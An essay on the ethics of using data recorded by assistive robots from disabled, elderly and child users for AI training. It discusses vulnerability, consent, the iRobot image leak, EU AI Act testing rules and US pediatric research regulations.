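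The robot's help can create that dependence. Suppose a family cancels its morning carer because the robot now manages breakfast, and six months later the provider changes its data terms. *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education* explains that what the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie and her co-authors call pathogenic vulnerability includes vulnerability arising from assistance.

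Deferential vulnerability, one of six types distinguished by the bioethicist Kenneth Kipnis, is harder to see. A man may agree to data collection because his daughter chose the robot, or because the nurse holding the form also helps him wash. Someone who isn't involved in his care should ask for his consent in private. Poverty can create what Kipnis calls allocational vulnerability, in which taking part in the research gives people something important that they otherwise lack. Isolation makes all of these problems worse, because nobody else reads the contract or notices that the robot is filming in the bathroom.

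### Three users

A wealthy engineer with quadriplegia counted as vulnerable under the old Common Rule but does not under the revised one, though nothing in his life has changed. He may well understand robot training better than the person selling him the robot. He can hire carers and a lawyer, so poverty and deference hardly matter. But he still depends on the provider if only one company makes a robot that can feed him. A software update could trigger this vulnerability by requiring him to let his data be used for general training or lose support. A binding promise of continued service would fix most of this problem, while excluding his data would leave him just as dependent and overrule a competent adult.

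Almost anyone would consider a care-home resident with mild dementia vulnerable. In *Ethical Robot Design Considerations for Individuals Suffering from a Neurodegenerative Disease*, Sylvester, Temesgen and colleagues imagine a resident called John who sends a robot to his room for his wallet, and the robot records financial or medical papers lying nearby. Suppose John also has mild dementia. He might understand a question about filming at ten in the morning but not at bedtime, when a tired member of staff brings the form. His vulnerability could also cascade. If the recordings show him losing track of his money, the home may take over his finances, and he will then have less say in everything else, including the robot. The provider would be right to take care with John because he is labelled "vulnerable", and can work out what that care involves by considering the layers of his vulnerability: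 asking him at an hour when he can understand the question, keeping staff out of the conversation, and keeping training footage away from the people who decide how he lives.

The third user is a man recovering from a stroke, whose wife is behind on the rent. A company offers them a free robot in return for recordings it can use for general training. Both have full capacity, but their income puts them on the list. If the company withdraws the offer for that reason, they lose the robot while richer families keep theirs. If it goes ahead, they can hardly refuse, though that doesn't settle whether the company is taking unfair advantage of them. The couple could send the robot back in the first week, but not once the wife has taken a day job that depends on the robot handing her husband his lunch. A single check before delivery would miss this change. *Layered vulnerability and researchers’ responsibilities*,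 which concerns Kenyan adolescents with HIV, similarly finds that some sources of vulnerability become clear only after a study has begun.

Luna's account handles all three cases better because it identifies something the provider can change. Its weakness is that somebody has to find the layers, and a company that wants the data has a motive to find very few. A list is harder for a company to evade, so it is best used to decide which deployments need an outside reviewer, who can then look for the layers.

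### The argument against exclusion

A cautious provider might decide to keep recordings of disabled people out of its training data altogether. The argument against this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models trained without disabled people serve them badly.
2. Excluding disabled people in order to protect them therefore harms them.
3. So some collection of data from disabled people is required.

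The conclusion doesn't quite follow unless we also assume that developers cannot get good enough data in some other way and that exclusion does more harm than recording.

*Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which the inclusive-design researcher Jutta Treviranus found that models for autonomous vehicles would run over a person who pushes a wheelchair backward. Adding examples of wheelchair users to the training data only made the models more confident in the same mistake. Treviranus suspected that moving backward was still too rare in the data. Her result supports the first premise, but it also means that a provider has to test whether more recordings solve the problem rather than assume that they will.

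More recent evidence comes from models that describe images, which robot developers often build on. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that mentioning a disability led models to infer things the image did not support and to describe people more negatively, with mobility impairments among the worst-affected categories. Explicit stereotyping was low. The audit tested descriptions, not physical help. The models may also have learned the negative tone from prejudiced text, and footage from disabled people's homes would not necessarily correct that.

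The physical help a person needs depends on their body. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026), which covers tasks such as helping someone stand up from a chair, notes that people's behavior varies widely with their condition, ability and build. If a robot is trained only on people who can push off with both legs, its training data will include no examples of people who can use only one.

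### Who is missing from the data

The documentation of common image collections rarely mentions older people. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (Park, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) examined 92 collections of face images. Five explicitly included people over 65, and one included people over 85. Only 24 gave any information about age, so the others may also contain older people.

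Representation is better in specialized datasets. Kamikubo and colleagues reviewed 190 datasets from disabled and older people, dating from 1984 to 2021, and found older adults well represented overall. Women and girls were underrepresented in the autism datasets, which matches a known gap in diagnosis. For 65 of the 190 datasets, the researchers found no sign that the creators intended to share the data. Part of the shortage therefore exists because data already collected isn't shared, and new recordings would not fix that.

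The shortage is more severe for robots that touch people. *GRACE* (2025), a system that uses functional assessment scores to predict how far a person can move, needed a new dataset, which the paper calls the first open one of its kind. Eleven participants used resistance bands to imitate the effects of conditions such as stroke and spinal cord injury. Each participant simulated four conditions, which produced 43 "users" after one technical failure. The bands can restrict movement, but they can't reproduce spasms or bouts of fatigue.

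Other substitutes avoid recording disabled people at home. The 2026 work on mobility assistance trained its robot on simulated people and has reached only preliminary real-world tests. In *HHI-Assist*, Saadatnejad, Hosseininejad and colleagues (2025) used motion capture to record people physically helping one another, and their model predicted both partners' movements better than earlier methods. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a planned open dataset in which care providers teach a robot assistive tasks over several visits. These projects weaken the case for recording everything a disabled user does. A provider should exhaust such sources first, but will still need some data from people whose movements nobody can convincingly imitate.

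Waiting for volunteers would also leave gaps. Menon, Carta and colleagues, in *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*, report that volunteers for technology trials tend to be young, male, well educated and wealthy. In one survey about social robots, only 5 percent of respondents were over 55. The engineer will probably volunteer, but his recordings won't teach a robot how to help John.

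### Children as therapeutic orphans

The history of drug testing in children is the best evidence that protective exclusion can do harm. Researchers once preferred children as subjects because children were easy to control. *Model Based Evaluation of Hypersensitivity Adverse Drug Reactions to Antimicrobial Agents* mentions that doctors tested the smallpox vaccine on 48 children in Philadelphia in 1802. Stricter rules followed a series of drug disasters, including thalidomide. Elzagallaai, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Precision Medicine in Paediatrics*, explain that these rules, notably the 1962 amendments to US drug law, inadvertently discouraged drug research in children. In 1968 the pediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans." Many drugs reached the market with a clause against use in children, because nobody had tested them on children. Doctors often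 prescribed them to children anyway, relying on experience or on data from adults.

The antibiotic chloramphenicol shows how a lack of data about a group can harm its members. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* describes a 1959 report of three newborns who developed grey baby syndrome, in which the abdomen swells and the circulation collapses. A study the next year found that newborns process the drug poorly, which suggested that they needed lower doses. These cases came before the 1962 amendments, so they are not evidence of the later rules' effects.

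Ethical caution was only one cause of the neglect. *Therapeutic Orphans*, from the German bioethics center DRZE, adds that medicines for children earn less money. *Rational Use of Medicine in Children* disputes Shirkey's account and traces the pediatric warnings to company lawyers who wanted to avoid lawsuits. It also notes that since 1997 US law has rewarded pediatric studies with six-month patent extensions. This can give drug companies a reason to run studies that children do not need. Robot companies could likewise cite the importance of including vulnerable users to justify recordings they want for other reasons.

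A duty to study a neglected group also doesn't guarantee that the group will benefit. Since 2003 the FDA has been able to require pediatric studies of certain new drugs. In *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025) found that companies had completed only 24.3 percent of 222 required studies due by the end of 2024 by their original deadlines. Ten years after approval, about half of the drugs had any label changes as a result of the studies. A robot company that collects data in the name of disabled users should therefore commit to a date by which it will show them an improvement.

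### How far the argument reaches

The argument gives developers a duty to seek data, but it does not oblige any particular disabled person to supply it. Distinctive movements could identify someone in a dataset, and Kamikubo and colleagues warn that others could use datasets meant to reduce bias to detect disabilities and discriminate. A provider should therefore start with the people who can most easily refuse, and involve someone like John only for what it cannot learn from them.

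The argument supports collecting data that improves assistance, but does not by itself support general training for unrelated markets. A warehouse gripper does not serve disabled people, so leaving their recordings out of its training data does them no harm. Shirkey objected that children lacked medicines tested for them, which is no reason to test drugs on children for the benefit of adults. The Helsinki conditions lead to the same conclusion, because a warehouse model meets no health need of the people recorded.

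The argument does apply to some products outside care. A carmaker has an excellent reason to want data on people who push their wheelchairs backward, and it can hire wheelchair users to demonstrate this on a test track, but it has no such reason to want footage of them eating breakfast. The maker of a general household robot may have a better case for collecting that footage, if disabled people will use the robot and the company can show that the recordings make it better at helping them.

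## Consent when the user depends on the robot

A company needs a disabled person's permission to use footage of them eating breakfast, even if it has an excellent reason to want it. Research ethicists usually treat consent as valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it, has the mental capacity to decide, chooses voluntarily and can withdraw later. Dependence on a robot mostly makes it harder to choose freely and to withdraw. A provider can also fail to meet the earlier conditions, for example by not giving people the relevant information, even when they aren't dependent.

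### What iRobot's testers knew

In 2020 iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, was running development robots with cameras in the homes of employees and volunteer testers. It needed pictures of real rooms to teach its vacuums to recognize obstacles, and it sent them to Scale AI, a company that hires contractors to label training data. Contractors in Venezuela then posted some of the pictures in private Facebook and Discord groups, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared* (2022). One picture showed a woman on the toilet and another showed a child.

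MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) follows up the magazine's December 2022 investigation, in which it exposed the leak and obtained 15 of the images. The reporter, Eileen Guo, says in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the contractors meant no harm and wanted colleagues' help with unfamiliar household objects. Strangers saw the picture of the woman even though it was included only for context and came with instructions not to label it.

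iRobot replied that none of the images came from customers. The people in the program were employees and "paid data collectors" who had signed consent agreements, and each robot carried a sticker warning of video recording. The company told the 15 people concerned and ended its contract with Scale AI. It saw nothing wrong in contractors looking at testers' faces, which its chief executive called necessary for training.

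iRobot would not show the magazine the agreements, but testers did. Half a dozen of them supplied similar versions of a document of about 1,300 words. Signing it meant acknowledging that iRobot might use video and images for a long list of purposes, among them "internal training, including machine learning and object detection." iRobot also promised to vet outside vendors and bind them to confidentiality. None of the forms that testers shared mentioned that other people would look at the images. A spokesman said that tests involving labelling had specific terms of their own.

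The testers' understanding depended mostly on what they already knew about AI. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, expected people to tag the videos and thought iRobot had disclosed this responsibly. Greg, a software engineer who had tested more than 50 products, assumed that people would step in only for cases the algorithm couldn't handle. Another tester thought the company would watch a video only if something had gone wrong with the robot. B, who got a $30 gift card for three months of daily collection, had assumed that only people within a company would do any viewing. Several Americans didn't know that their data would go abroad. Some testers admitted to skimming the agreement, but MIT Technology Review found the same confusion among people who said they had read everything.

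These volunteers were well placed to give informed consent. Many knew about technology, none needed the vacuum, and anyone who quit lost at most a gift card worth $30 to $120. Yet most of those who came forward had missed the fact they later cared about most. Their accounts show that a company can obtain a signature for "machine learning" from an engineer who doesn't know that this means a stranger in another country looking at his bathroom. They don't show how common the misunderstanding was among all testers, because the sample is small and consists of people upset enough to contact a reporter.

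The leak was a security failure that better consent forms would not have prevented. Igor made this distinction when he wrote that the agreement did not excuse the poor handling of the data. But even with perfect security, the testers still would not have known who was looking at them.

The provider of an assistive robot should tell the user who will watch the recordings, in which country and for which employer, and whether her face will be visible. After a week of recording for her use only, someone could also sit down with her, play a few of the clips, including one she would rather nobody saw, and ask whether the provider may share them with labellers.

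### Believing that every recording is for one's own care

People can have all the facts about a study and still misunderstand it. In 1982, the American psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues coined the term "therapeutic misconception" for a mistake they kept finding among patients in psychiatric research. These patients assumed that researchers had designed the study around their personal needs, as a doctor designs treatment. In interviews the group published in 1987, 55 of 80 participants did not understand that chance would determine their treatment, and 32 of them believed the researchers would choose whatever suited them best.

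A user of an assistive robot can easily make a similar mistake and believe that all the recording serves her own care. This is reasonable to believe, because some of it does. The robot came through an occupational therapist, it has learned how long she takes to close her hand on a cup, and the company's engineers ask how she is getting on. But she cannot tell from her daily use of the robot which clips later help train a warehouse gripper.

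The comparison with clinical trials is imperfect. A trial patient may receive a worse treatment than his doctor would have chosen, while general training need not change the help the robot gives. The user misunderstands where her recordings go, which still matters to consent because she may be giving up privacy for a benefit she will never receive.

Some users who wrongly believe that their own robot depends on sharing their recordings would agree to share them anyway, out of generosity or curiosity, so the false belief does little to undermine their consent. But the provider can't tell who these users are without first correcting the belief. It could find most misunderstandings by asking, "If we stopped using your recordings for other products, what would change for you?" For purely general training, the right answer is "nothing." A user who answers that the robot would forget how to hand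 her a cup isn't ready to consent. A provider that describes general training with phrases such as "help your robot get smarter" is creating this misunderstanding itself.

### Capacity that varies with the hour

Appelbaum also helped to develop the usual way of assessing capacity, which tests whether a person can understand the information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason about the options and express a choice. People with dementia often lose these abilities unevenly. John, the care-home resident with mild dementia, might understand that strangers watch the videos but assume they wouldn't be interested in his.

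Mental capacity is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. A user may be able to decide that he wants the robot to fetch his wallet, even if he can't follow an explanation of how his data would be used for general training. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, someone who retains the relevant information only briefly may still be able to decide. That rule suits a single decision, such as whether to have an injection. But a robot may record for two years, and a user who forgets the arrangement within hours cannot use his right to end it. The provider would have to keep asking him and treat changing answers as a refusal.

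*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 publications and then consulted two groups of experts on the ethics of technology, some of whom questioned whether nursing-home patients can truly give informed consent to data collection. The review concentrated on social robots and left out physical assistive ones. The experts' concern is sensible, but they did not measure patients' capacity to consent. A provider that took the concern as a reason not to ask any resident for consent would repeat the mistake of the review boards that exclude all psychiatric inpatients without testing any of them.

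Many people who can't decide alone can decide with help. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to provide the support that disabled people need to exercise their legal capacity. In a care home, the supporter might use pictures, repeat the explanation, or know that a resident says "fine" when he wants a conversation to end. The supporter must not make the choice for him and shouldn't work for anyone who wants the data. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation* (Markelius, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable problem at British universities, where the institution that decides on disabled students' support also funds and controls much of the advice about it. Student groups offer an independent alternative there, but few care homes have an equivalent.

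The person who answers a consent request may not be the person the robot assists. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, point out that older people are the intended beneficiaries of these systems but often not the main users. In private homes, relatives frequently set up the robot and deal with faults. In care homes, staff handle the alerts and sensor data. A consent request that appears during setup will therefore often reach a daughter or a nurse. Their interests can differ from the resident's, since clinicians may want detailed data where the resident wants strict limits.

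Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend visible consent and mute controls, indicators that show what the robot is sensing, blurred views where detail is unnecessary, and stored summaries in place of raw recordings. These are good defaults. For someone with dementia, the blurring and summaries are probably more useful than the controls, because they work even when the person has forgotten what the robot's indicator light means.

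If John can't decide even with support, a proxy may have to consent for him. (Parents who decide for children face separate research rules.) A proxy usually asks what would be best for the person, or what he would have chosen himself. If the recordings are used to adapt John's own robot, the proxy could consent on either basis. General training doesn't benefit him, so the proxy can hardly argue that it is best for him. She needs evidence that he would have wanted it, such as a statement he made early in his illness or a lifelong habit of volunteering for studies, rather than just a recollection that he never minded cameras.

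The proxy may also benefit from the robot. Brenda Marquis in New Hampshire can now leave her husband with their robot while she shops, which greatly helps them both. But if a provider offered such a robot only to households that let their data be used for general training, a spouse's decision about her husband's privacy would also affect her own free time. Someone outside the household should share that decision.

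English law sets further limits on research with adults who lack capacity. The research must concern their condition, and researchers must have reason to think it would be less effective with people who can consent. It must also either benefit the participants without burdening them disproportionately, or carry little risk and produce knowledge about the condition or the care of others who have it. Training a feeding robot on residents' meals might meet these tests, but training a hotel-kitchen robot on them could not. The tests are a good guide to what a proxy should accept, even if a company argues that its product development isn't research.

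A proxy's consent also doesn't override the resident's objection. Under the same English rules, researchers must generally stop if the person appears to object, including by showing signs of resistance. People with advanced dementia object by turning away, covering the lens or telling the robot to go home. These signs can be ambiguous. A man who pushes the robot's arm away at lunch may dislike the camera, the spoon or the food, and staff may need days to work out which. The provider can stop using his recordings for general training immediately, because he loses nothing if it has misread him.

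### When help comes only with data collection

The chief executive of 1X has described data collection as part of the bargain for people who buy its household robot. A healthy buyer who dislikes the bargain can load the dishwasher himself. Someone who can't lift a glass is in a different position, and there is a straightforward argument that her consent would be defective:

1. Consent is valid only if the person gives it voluntarily.
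2. A person does not agree voluntarily if she has no acceptable alternative to agreeing.
3. A user who needs a robot's help, and can get it only by allowing general training, has no acceptable alternative.
4. So her consent to general training is not valid.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second is false as it stands, because a man with a burst appendix can validly consent to surgery even though he has no acceptable alternative. His case differs from the woman's because the surgery is itself the help he needs. General training does not put the cup in her hand, and the provider has only made it a condition of using the robot that does. The premise should therefore be narrower: consent is defective when someone could give necessary help without a certain condition but insists on it anyway, and the person can't reasonably do without the help.

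Similarly, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone judging whether consent is free must take "utmost account" of whether people can get a service only by consenting to data processing that the service doesn't need.

Under the narrower premise, a provider is not at fault if it could not supply the robot without the data, perhaps because investors pay for the machines to get the recordings. Some start-ups may be in this position, but any company would prefer to believe it is, so the provider should have to show an outsider its costs and explain why it can't charge money instead.

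Whether the third premise is true depends on the user. Keith, who eats with a Stretch robot, also has care partners who could feed him, and he should decide whether that is an acceptable alternative. The premise is plainly true for a woman who lives alone, sees a carer twice a day and may go thirsty without the robot.

An offer of a robot in exchange for training data can be unfair even if it benefits the user. She is better off at first, since she had no robot before, and declaring her consent invalid would not in itself give her any help. But people in danger can benefit even from outrageous bargains. In 1903 an English court heard about a tug master who had demanded £1,000 from a ship in distress, "or no rope." The judge set the agreement aside and awarded him £200 for the rescue. A similar remedy would suit the robot's user, who should keep the help without having to provide training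 data.

The reply also fails if the provider adds the condition after the user has cancelled her morning carer, because refusing would then leave her worse off than she was before she dealt with the company.

Another reply is that nobody should second-guess a competent disabled adult. Disabled people have had far too many decisions made for them, and a user who has weighed having strangers watch her eat against being able to drink without help knows more about both than an ethicist does. This seems a good argument against banning such data collection, but not against requiring providers to offer the robot on the same terms to people who refuse. Under that requirement, she can still consent without anyone judging her reasons, and the provider has better grounds for believing that she means it.

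If the provider would rather leave the market than offer the robot without collecting data, a regulator who required it to offer the two separately would be overriding the user's choice to accept both. When a new robot truly depends on data for its funding, it seems better to let adults with the capacity to consent accept a conditional offer, subject to outside review, than to forbid it. This justification does not apply to a robot already in someone's home.

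The Belmont Report defines coercion as an overt threat of harm made to obtain compliance, so the word does not fit many of these cases. Threatening to end software support for users who refuse data collection comes close to coercion. The provider has to withdraw the threat, because explaining it more clearly will not help.

Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it distorts someone's judgment of the risks. A free robot might do this to a couple who are behind on the rent, if wanting it stops them from asking who will see the recordings. A waiting period helps, as does a reviewer who checks that the risks would be reasonable for anybody, in which case a generous offer does no harm.

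A user with no acceptable alternative to the robot may face no threat and may judge the risks soundly. Making the offer less generous, the usual remedy for undue inducement, would only give her a worse robot. Letting her use the robot without contributing data to general training would help her, as would giving her another way to get a drink.

### The other people in the room

iRobot's agreement left one tester to vouch for everyone who lived in the house. The company says it encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive from the robot's path, "including children." That is a lot to ask of the parents of a toddler, and it is impossible for someone who needs a carer beside her. Deirdre Mulligan, a co-author of the 2016 paper on therapeutic robots, told MIT Technology Review that a manufacturer can't hand all responsibility for the privacy of a home to an employee or a volunteer.

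Housemates live with the robot every day, so each adult should decide separately whether to consent. If a husband refuses, his wife can still have the robot's help, provided that recordings in which he appears stay out of the training set. This is harder in care homes, where residents can't realistically avoid shared areas such as the lounge for long. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a guide for robot designers based on the review by Abbo and colleagues, gives the example of robots that let remote viewers see into shared areas of long-term care homes, where other residents may never have agreed to it.

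Visitors can leave, but few will read a privacy notice when they arrive. A sticker or a light can show them that the robot is recording, but seeing it doesn't mean that they consent. iRobot says that its retail vacuums immediately delete any image in which they detect a person. If an assistive robot did the same, it couldn't produce useful training data, because its user is in most of the images. To delete only the visitors, it would have to recognize the user, which means storing more information about her face or body. The robot could avoid this problem by recording for training only in sessions that the user starts, when she is alone or with people who have agreed, but it would collect less data.

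Care workers have the least freedom to object. The client or an agency pays them, and a worker who complains about the camera may get fewer shifts. European data protection authorities generally doubt, for much the same reason, that employees can freely consent to an employer's use of their data. An agency can't consent on a worker's behalf. Although her corrections may be valuable training data, the provider should leave her shifts out of general training by default and let her opt in privately, so that neither the client nor the agency learns who declined.

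### Withdrawing after the model exists

Suppose the woman with the tremor withdraws her consent to general training. The provider can stop recording for that purpose the same day and delete the clips from its servers soon afterwards. It must then trace the copies it sent to labelling companies and partners, which it can do only if it kept track of them. This can go badly wrong, as it did with the iRobot pictures, because nobody can recall an image once it has been shared in a chat group.

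Deleting a user's recordings does not change models already trained on them, and removing one person's contribution from a trained model is technically difficult. Leaving her recordings out of the next model's training data helps only if the company trains that model from scratch. Developers often train an existing model further instead, and the new version then inherits the effect of her recordings.

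A consent form that promises withdrawal "at any time" is misleading unless it explains what will happen to models already trained on the user's data. A provider could make the promise more honest by holding each clip for, say, two months before any training, and telling the user when that period ends. Until then, she could withdraw an embarrassing clip completely. Afterwards she could stop new uses of the clip but could not undo earlier ones, and she should know this before she signs.

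A user must also be able to withdraw from some uses of her data without giving up the robot. If her only choice is between full participation and sending the robot back, she has no practical way to withdraw. She needs to be able to refuse the use of her data for general training while the robot continues to learn how she holds a cup.

### Europe's rules for real-world testing

For some robots that companies test before sale, *Article 61* of the EU AI Act requires freely given, informed consent before a person takes part in a test under real-world conditions. The provider must explain the test's nature, aims and conditions, how long the person will take part, and any likely inconvenience. It must tell people that they can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any detriment. It must also tell them how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded,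 and whom to contact. The provider must date and document the consent and give a copy to the person or their legal representative.

*Article 60* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to have a testing plan and a national authority's approval, though in many cases 30 days without a reply count as approval. A test may last six months and be extended once by up to six more. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must be "appropriately protected," which the article does not define. Anyone who withdraws may demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but withdrawal does not affect activities already carried out. A company would probably cite that clause to justify keeping a model it had already trained.

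These rules cover only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, extended Article 60 to more regulated products, including medical devices, a group that could include a new exoskeleton. The same law moved machinery, the likely category for many general-purpose robots, to a separate regime. The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* lets member states allow real-world tests of such machines if they adopt a framework that keeps the rules on consent, vulnerable people, time limits and withdrawal. A robot that only gives reminders may not be high-risk, since AI used solely for assistance or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

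Most of the Act, including the articles on testing, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated in October). But the amending law postponed until 2 August 2028 both the main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products and the rule for deciding which products are high-risk. A company could argue that the consent rules do not bind its robot until then. A court might well disagree, and using this argument to avoid asking disabled people for consent would be hard to defend ethically.

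Even where the rules clearly apply, they leave gaps. They do not expressly require a provider to explain who will look at the recordings, which is what iRobot's testers most wanted to know, although the GDPR separately requires companies to disclose the recipients of personal data or at least their categories. The rules protect people who participate in a test, and a visiting neighbour or a night carer may not count as a participant. They also stop applying once the robot is on the market, so the manufacturer can then record a customer's meals for years without being subject to Article 60.

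## What pediatric research ethics permits

Parents can agree to a robot that helps their child walk, because the child gains from it. It is less obvious that they may let a company keep the recordings to build products for other people. In the 1970s, research ethicists argued over a similar question, whether a parent may enrol a child in a study that will not help that child. US rules on research with children still follow the resulting compromise.

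### Ramsey and McCormick

The dispute began at Willowbrook State School in New York, a school for children with intellectual disabilities, where Saul Krugman's team deliberately infected children with hepatitis to study the disease. Their parents had signed consent forms, but for a time the overcrowded school admitted new children only to its hepatitis unit, so some families had no other way to get a place. *Henry K. Beecher and the Oversight of Research in Children* recounts how the physician Henry Beecher's criticism of the studies led to a debate between two theologians, Paul Ramsey and Richard McCormick. The main papers, listed in DRZE's *The Ramsey-McCormick Debate*, date from 1974 to 1977.

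*Ethical Considerations for Research on Housing-Related Health Hazards Involving Children* (National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, 2005) describes two objections Ramsey raised to enrolling children in research that does not benefit them. First, he argued that such research requires the participant's own consent, which a child can't give, so researchers who enrol her use her merely as a means. Second, he argued that her parents can't consent for her, because they hold their authority in trust and must use it in her interest.

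McCormick replied that children, like everyone else, have a duty to help other people when the burden is small. He argued that a parent who enrols a child in a study with minimal risk is only choosing what the child ought to choose. The argument applies only when the risk is low, since nobody has a duty to accept serious danger for strangers.

The National Commission, the federal body that also wrote the Belmont Report, reviewed the debate in 1977 and accepted neither position in full. It responded to McCormick that adults refuse to do many things they ought to do, and that respecting them means accepting their refusal, so a duty to help doesn't show that the child would consent. But Ramsey's ban seemed too restrictive to the Commission, because it would block important knowledge even where the risk was tiny.

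Some writers offered a different defense, arguing that parents should teach unselfishness and that a child who takes part willingly benefits morally. Asking children to help strangers has everyday precedents. Parents make them shovel a neighbor's snow, and the charity Habitat for Humanity lets ten-year-olds clear debris from building sites.

Neither defense works well for general training. McCormick had in mind a duty to people who need help, and that duty hardly extends to a logistics company. Few adults think they ought to give a robot maker recordings of themselves for free. The educational defense requires a child to know that she is helping, as she does when she shovels snow from a neighbor's path. She learns nothing about unselfishness if she has forgotten that a camera is recording her.

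### Judging each procedure separately

The Commission also refused to classify whole studies as "therapeutic" or "nontherapeutic." It worried that researchers could add purely scientific procedures to a study that included treatment and have them approved under the looser standard for treatment. The philosopher Charles Weijer later proposed component analysis, in which reviewers judge each procedure by its own risks and benefits, so that the benefits of therapy cannot justify the risks of a procedure added for research.

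The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine give the example of a study that tries to remove cockroach allergens from the homes of asthmatic children. This may help the children, but the study's skin tests are done for research, so their risk has to be acceptable without counting the cleaner home as a benefit.

In 1983 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted rules based on the Commission's recommendations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017) sets out four categories of research involving children. In all of them, researchers must make adequate provision for seeking the child's agreement and the parents' permission.

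| Section | Risk and benefit | Further conditions | Parents who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | None | One may be enough |
| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives | One may be enough |
| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal risk, with no direct benefit | The experience resembles what the child already meets in care or at school, and the study is likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's condition | Normally both |
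| 46.407 | Research that fits none of the other sections | The study addresses a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, and the HHS Secretary approves it after expert and public comment | Normally both |

Minimal risk means risk no greater than that of ordinary daily life or routine examinations.

### A seven-year-old in a gait trainer

Suppose Ana, who is seven and has cerebral palsy, practises walking in a robotic gait trainer that supports her body and moves her legs. The manufacturer wants to keep the video and joint data permanently and use them to train several products, including a warehouse robot that carries boxes.

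The therapy belongs under section 46.405. Some thin evidence suggests that such machines can help. NIH's *Robotic exoskeleton offers potential new approach to alleviating crouch gait* (2017) describes a powered knee brace tested on seven people aged 5 to 19 who had cerebral palsy and walked with bent knees. Six of them straightened their knees 8 to 37 degrees further, which matched or exceeded the average gain from surgery, and their own muscles kept working. The study was small and short, and all seven could already walk at least 30 feet without an aid. The section requires only a prospect of benefit, and this evidence is enough to show one, but a review board would still have to compare the machine with Ana's other options.

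The machine needs joint and force readings to time each step, so these are part of the therapy. Section 46.405 also covers video that her physiotherapist watches to see whether her left heel is coming down, because this monitoring is likely to contribute to her well-being. Footage that the company keeps for the warehouse robot does not benefit her.

Under component analysis, the company can't justify keeping Ana's footage by arguing that she gets the gait trainer free or that warehouse profits will pay for better children's devices. It could give her the same therapy without keeping the footage, so the therapy is not a benefit of keeping it. Keeping the footage therefore has to qualify as minimal risk under section 46.404 or meet the conditions of section 46.406.

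Section 46.406 is the more promising option for a company that admits to some risk. Even if the risk is only slightly above minimal, and the experience is familiar to Ana because people film her in therapy, the study must meet another condition. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit* requires that the study be likely to produce knowledge about her condition that is "of vital importance for the understanding or amelioration" of it. Finding a better way to carry boxes teaches nobody about cerebral palsy, so the warehouse robot fails this condition even if it works well and Ana's parents are happy to help. Section 46.407 doesn't help either, because a shortage of warehouse labor isn't a problem of children's health or welfare.

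Using her recordings to improve gait trainers for other children with cerebral palsy might be permitted. But "vital" is a strict standard, and the company would have to show that it needs recordings like hers for more than making steps slightly smoother. If it wants the same clip for both products, a reviewer can allow the gait trainer use and refuse the warehouse use, in which case the company must keep the clip out of the warehouse dataset.

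### Whether permanent video is a minimal risk

That leaves section 46.404. Filming a child may seem to qualify easily, because parents do it often, physiotherapists do it to study a patient's gait, and it doesn't hurt.

The comparison with daily life is weaker for a recording that a company keeps forever. A family video mostly stays among people who love the child, whereas a training clip may pass to labelling contractors, as happened to iRobot's picture of a child. The clip could also surface at any time in the 70 years Ana may have ahead of her. The assessment of risk should include the length of storage, because small yearly risks add up. Nobody knows the true rate of leaks, but if the chance were a hypothetical one in 200 each year, independently of other years, it would be about 2.5 percent over five years and about 30 percent over 70.

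Reviewers also disagree about whose daily life sets the standard. The National Commission wrote of healthy children, but the regulations left out "healthy." If Ana's own life is the standard, a company can argue that clinicians already film and measure her constantly, so another recording adds little. Disabled children would then get less protection because they have already lost more privacy. An Institute of Medicine committee recommended in 2004 that boards use the experience of average, healthy children, which seems much fairer. By that standard, the recording would not count as ordinary, because strangers do not normally study video of a healthy seven-year-old's legs for years.

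The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine report that review boards vary greatly in how they apply the term "minimal risk", so practice gives little guidance. However, HHS guidance allows boards to consider whether safeguards bring a procedure within minimal risk. Recording joint angles without a child's face and deleting them after one round of training would probably qualify, although an unusual gait can identify a child. The DREAM dataset on autism therapy similarly includes children's movements but not the video. Identifiable footage that a company stores indefinitely and shows to contractors is very hard to call minimal risk. Since it also fails section 46.406, these rules would not permit its use for the warehouse robot.

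### Who has to follow these rules

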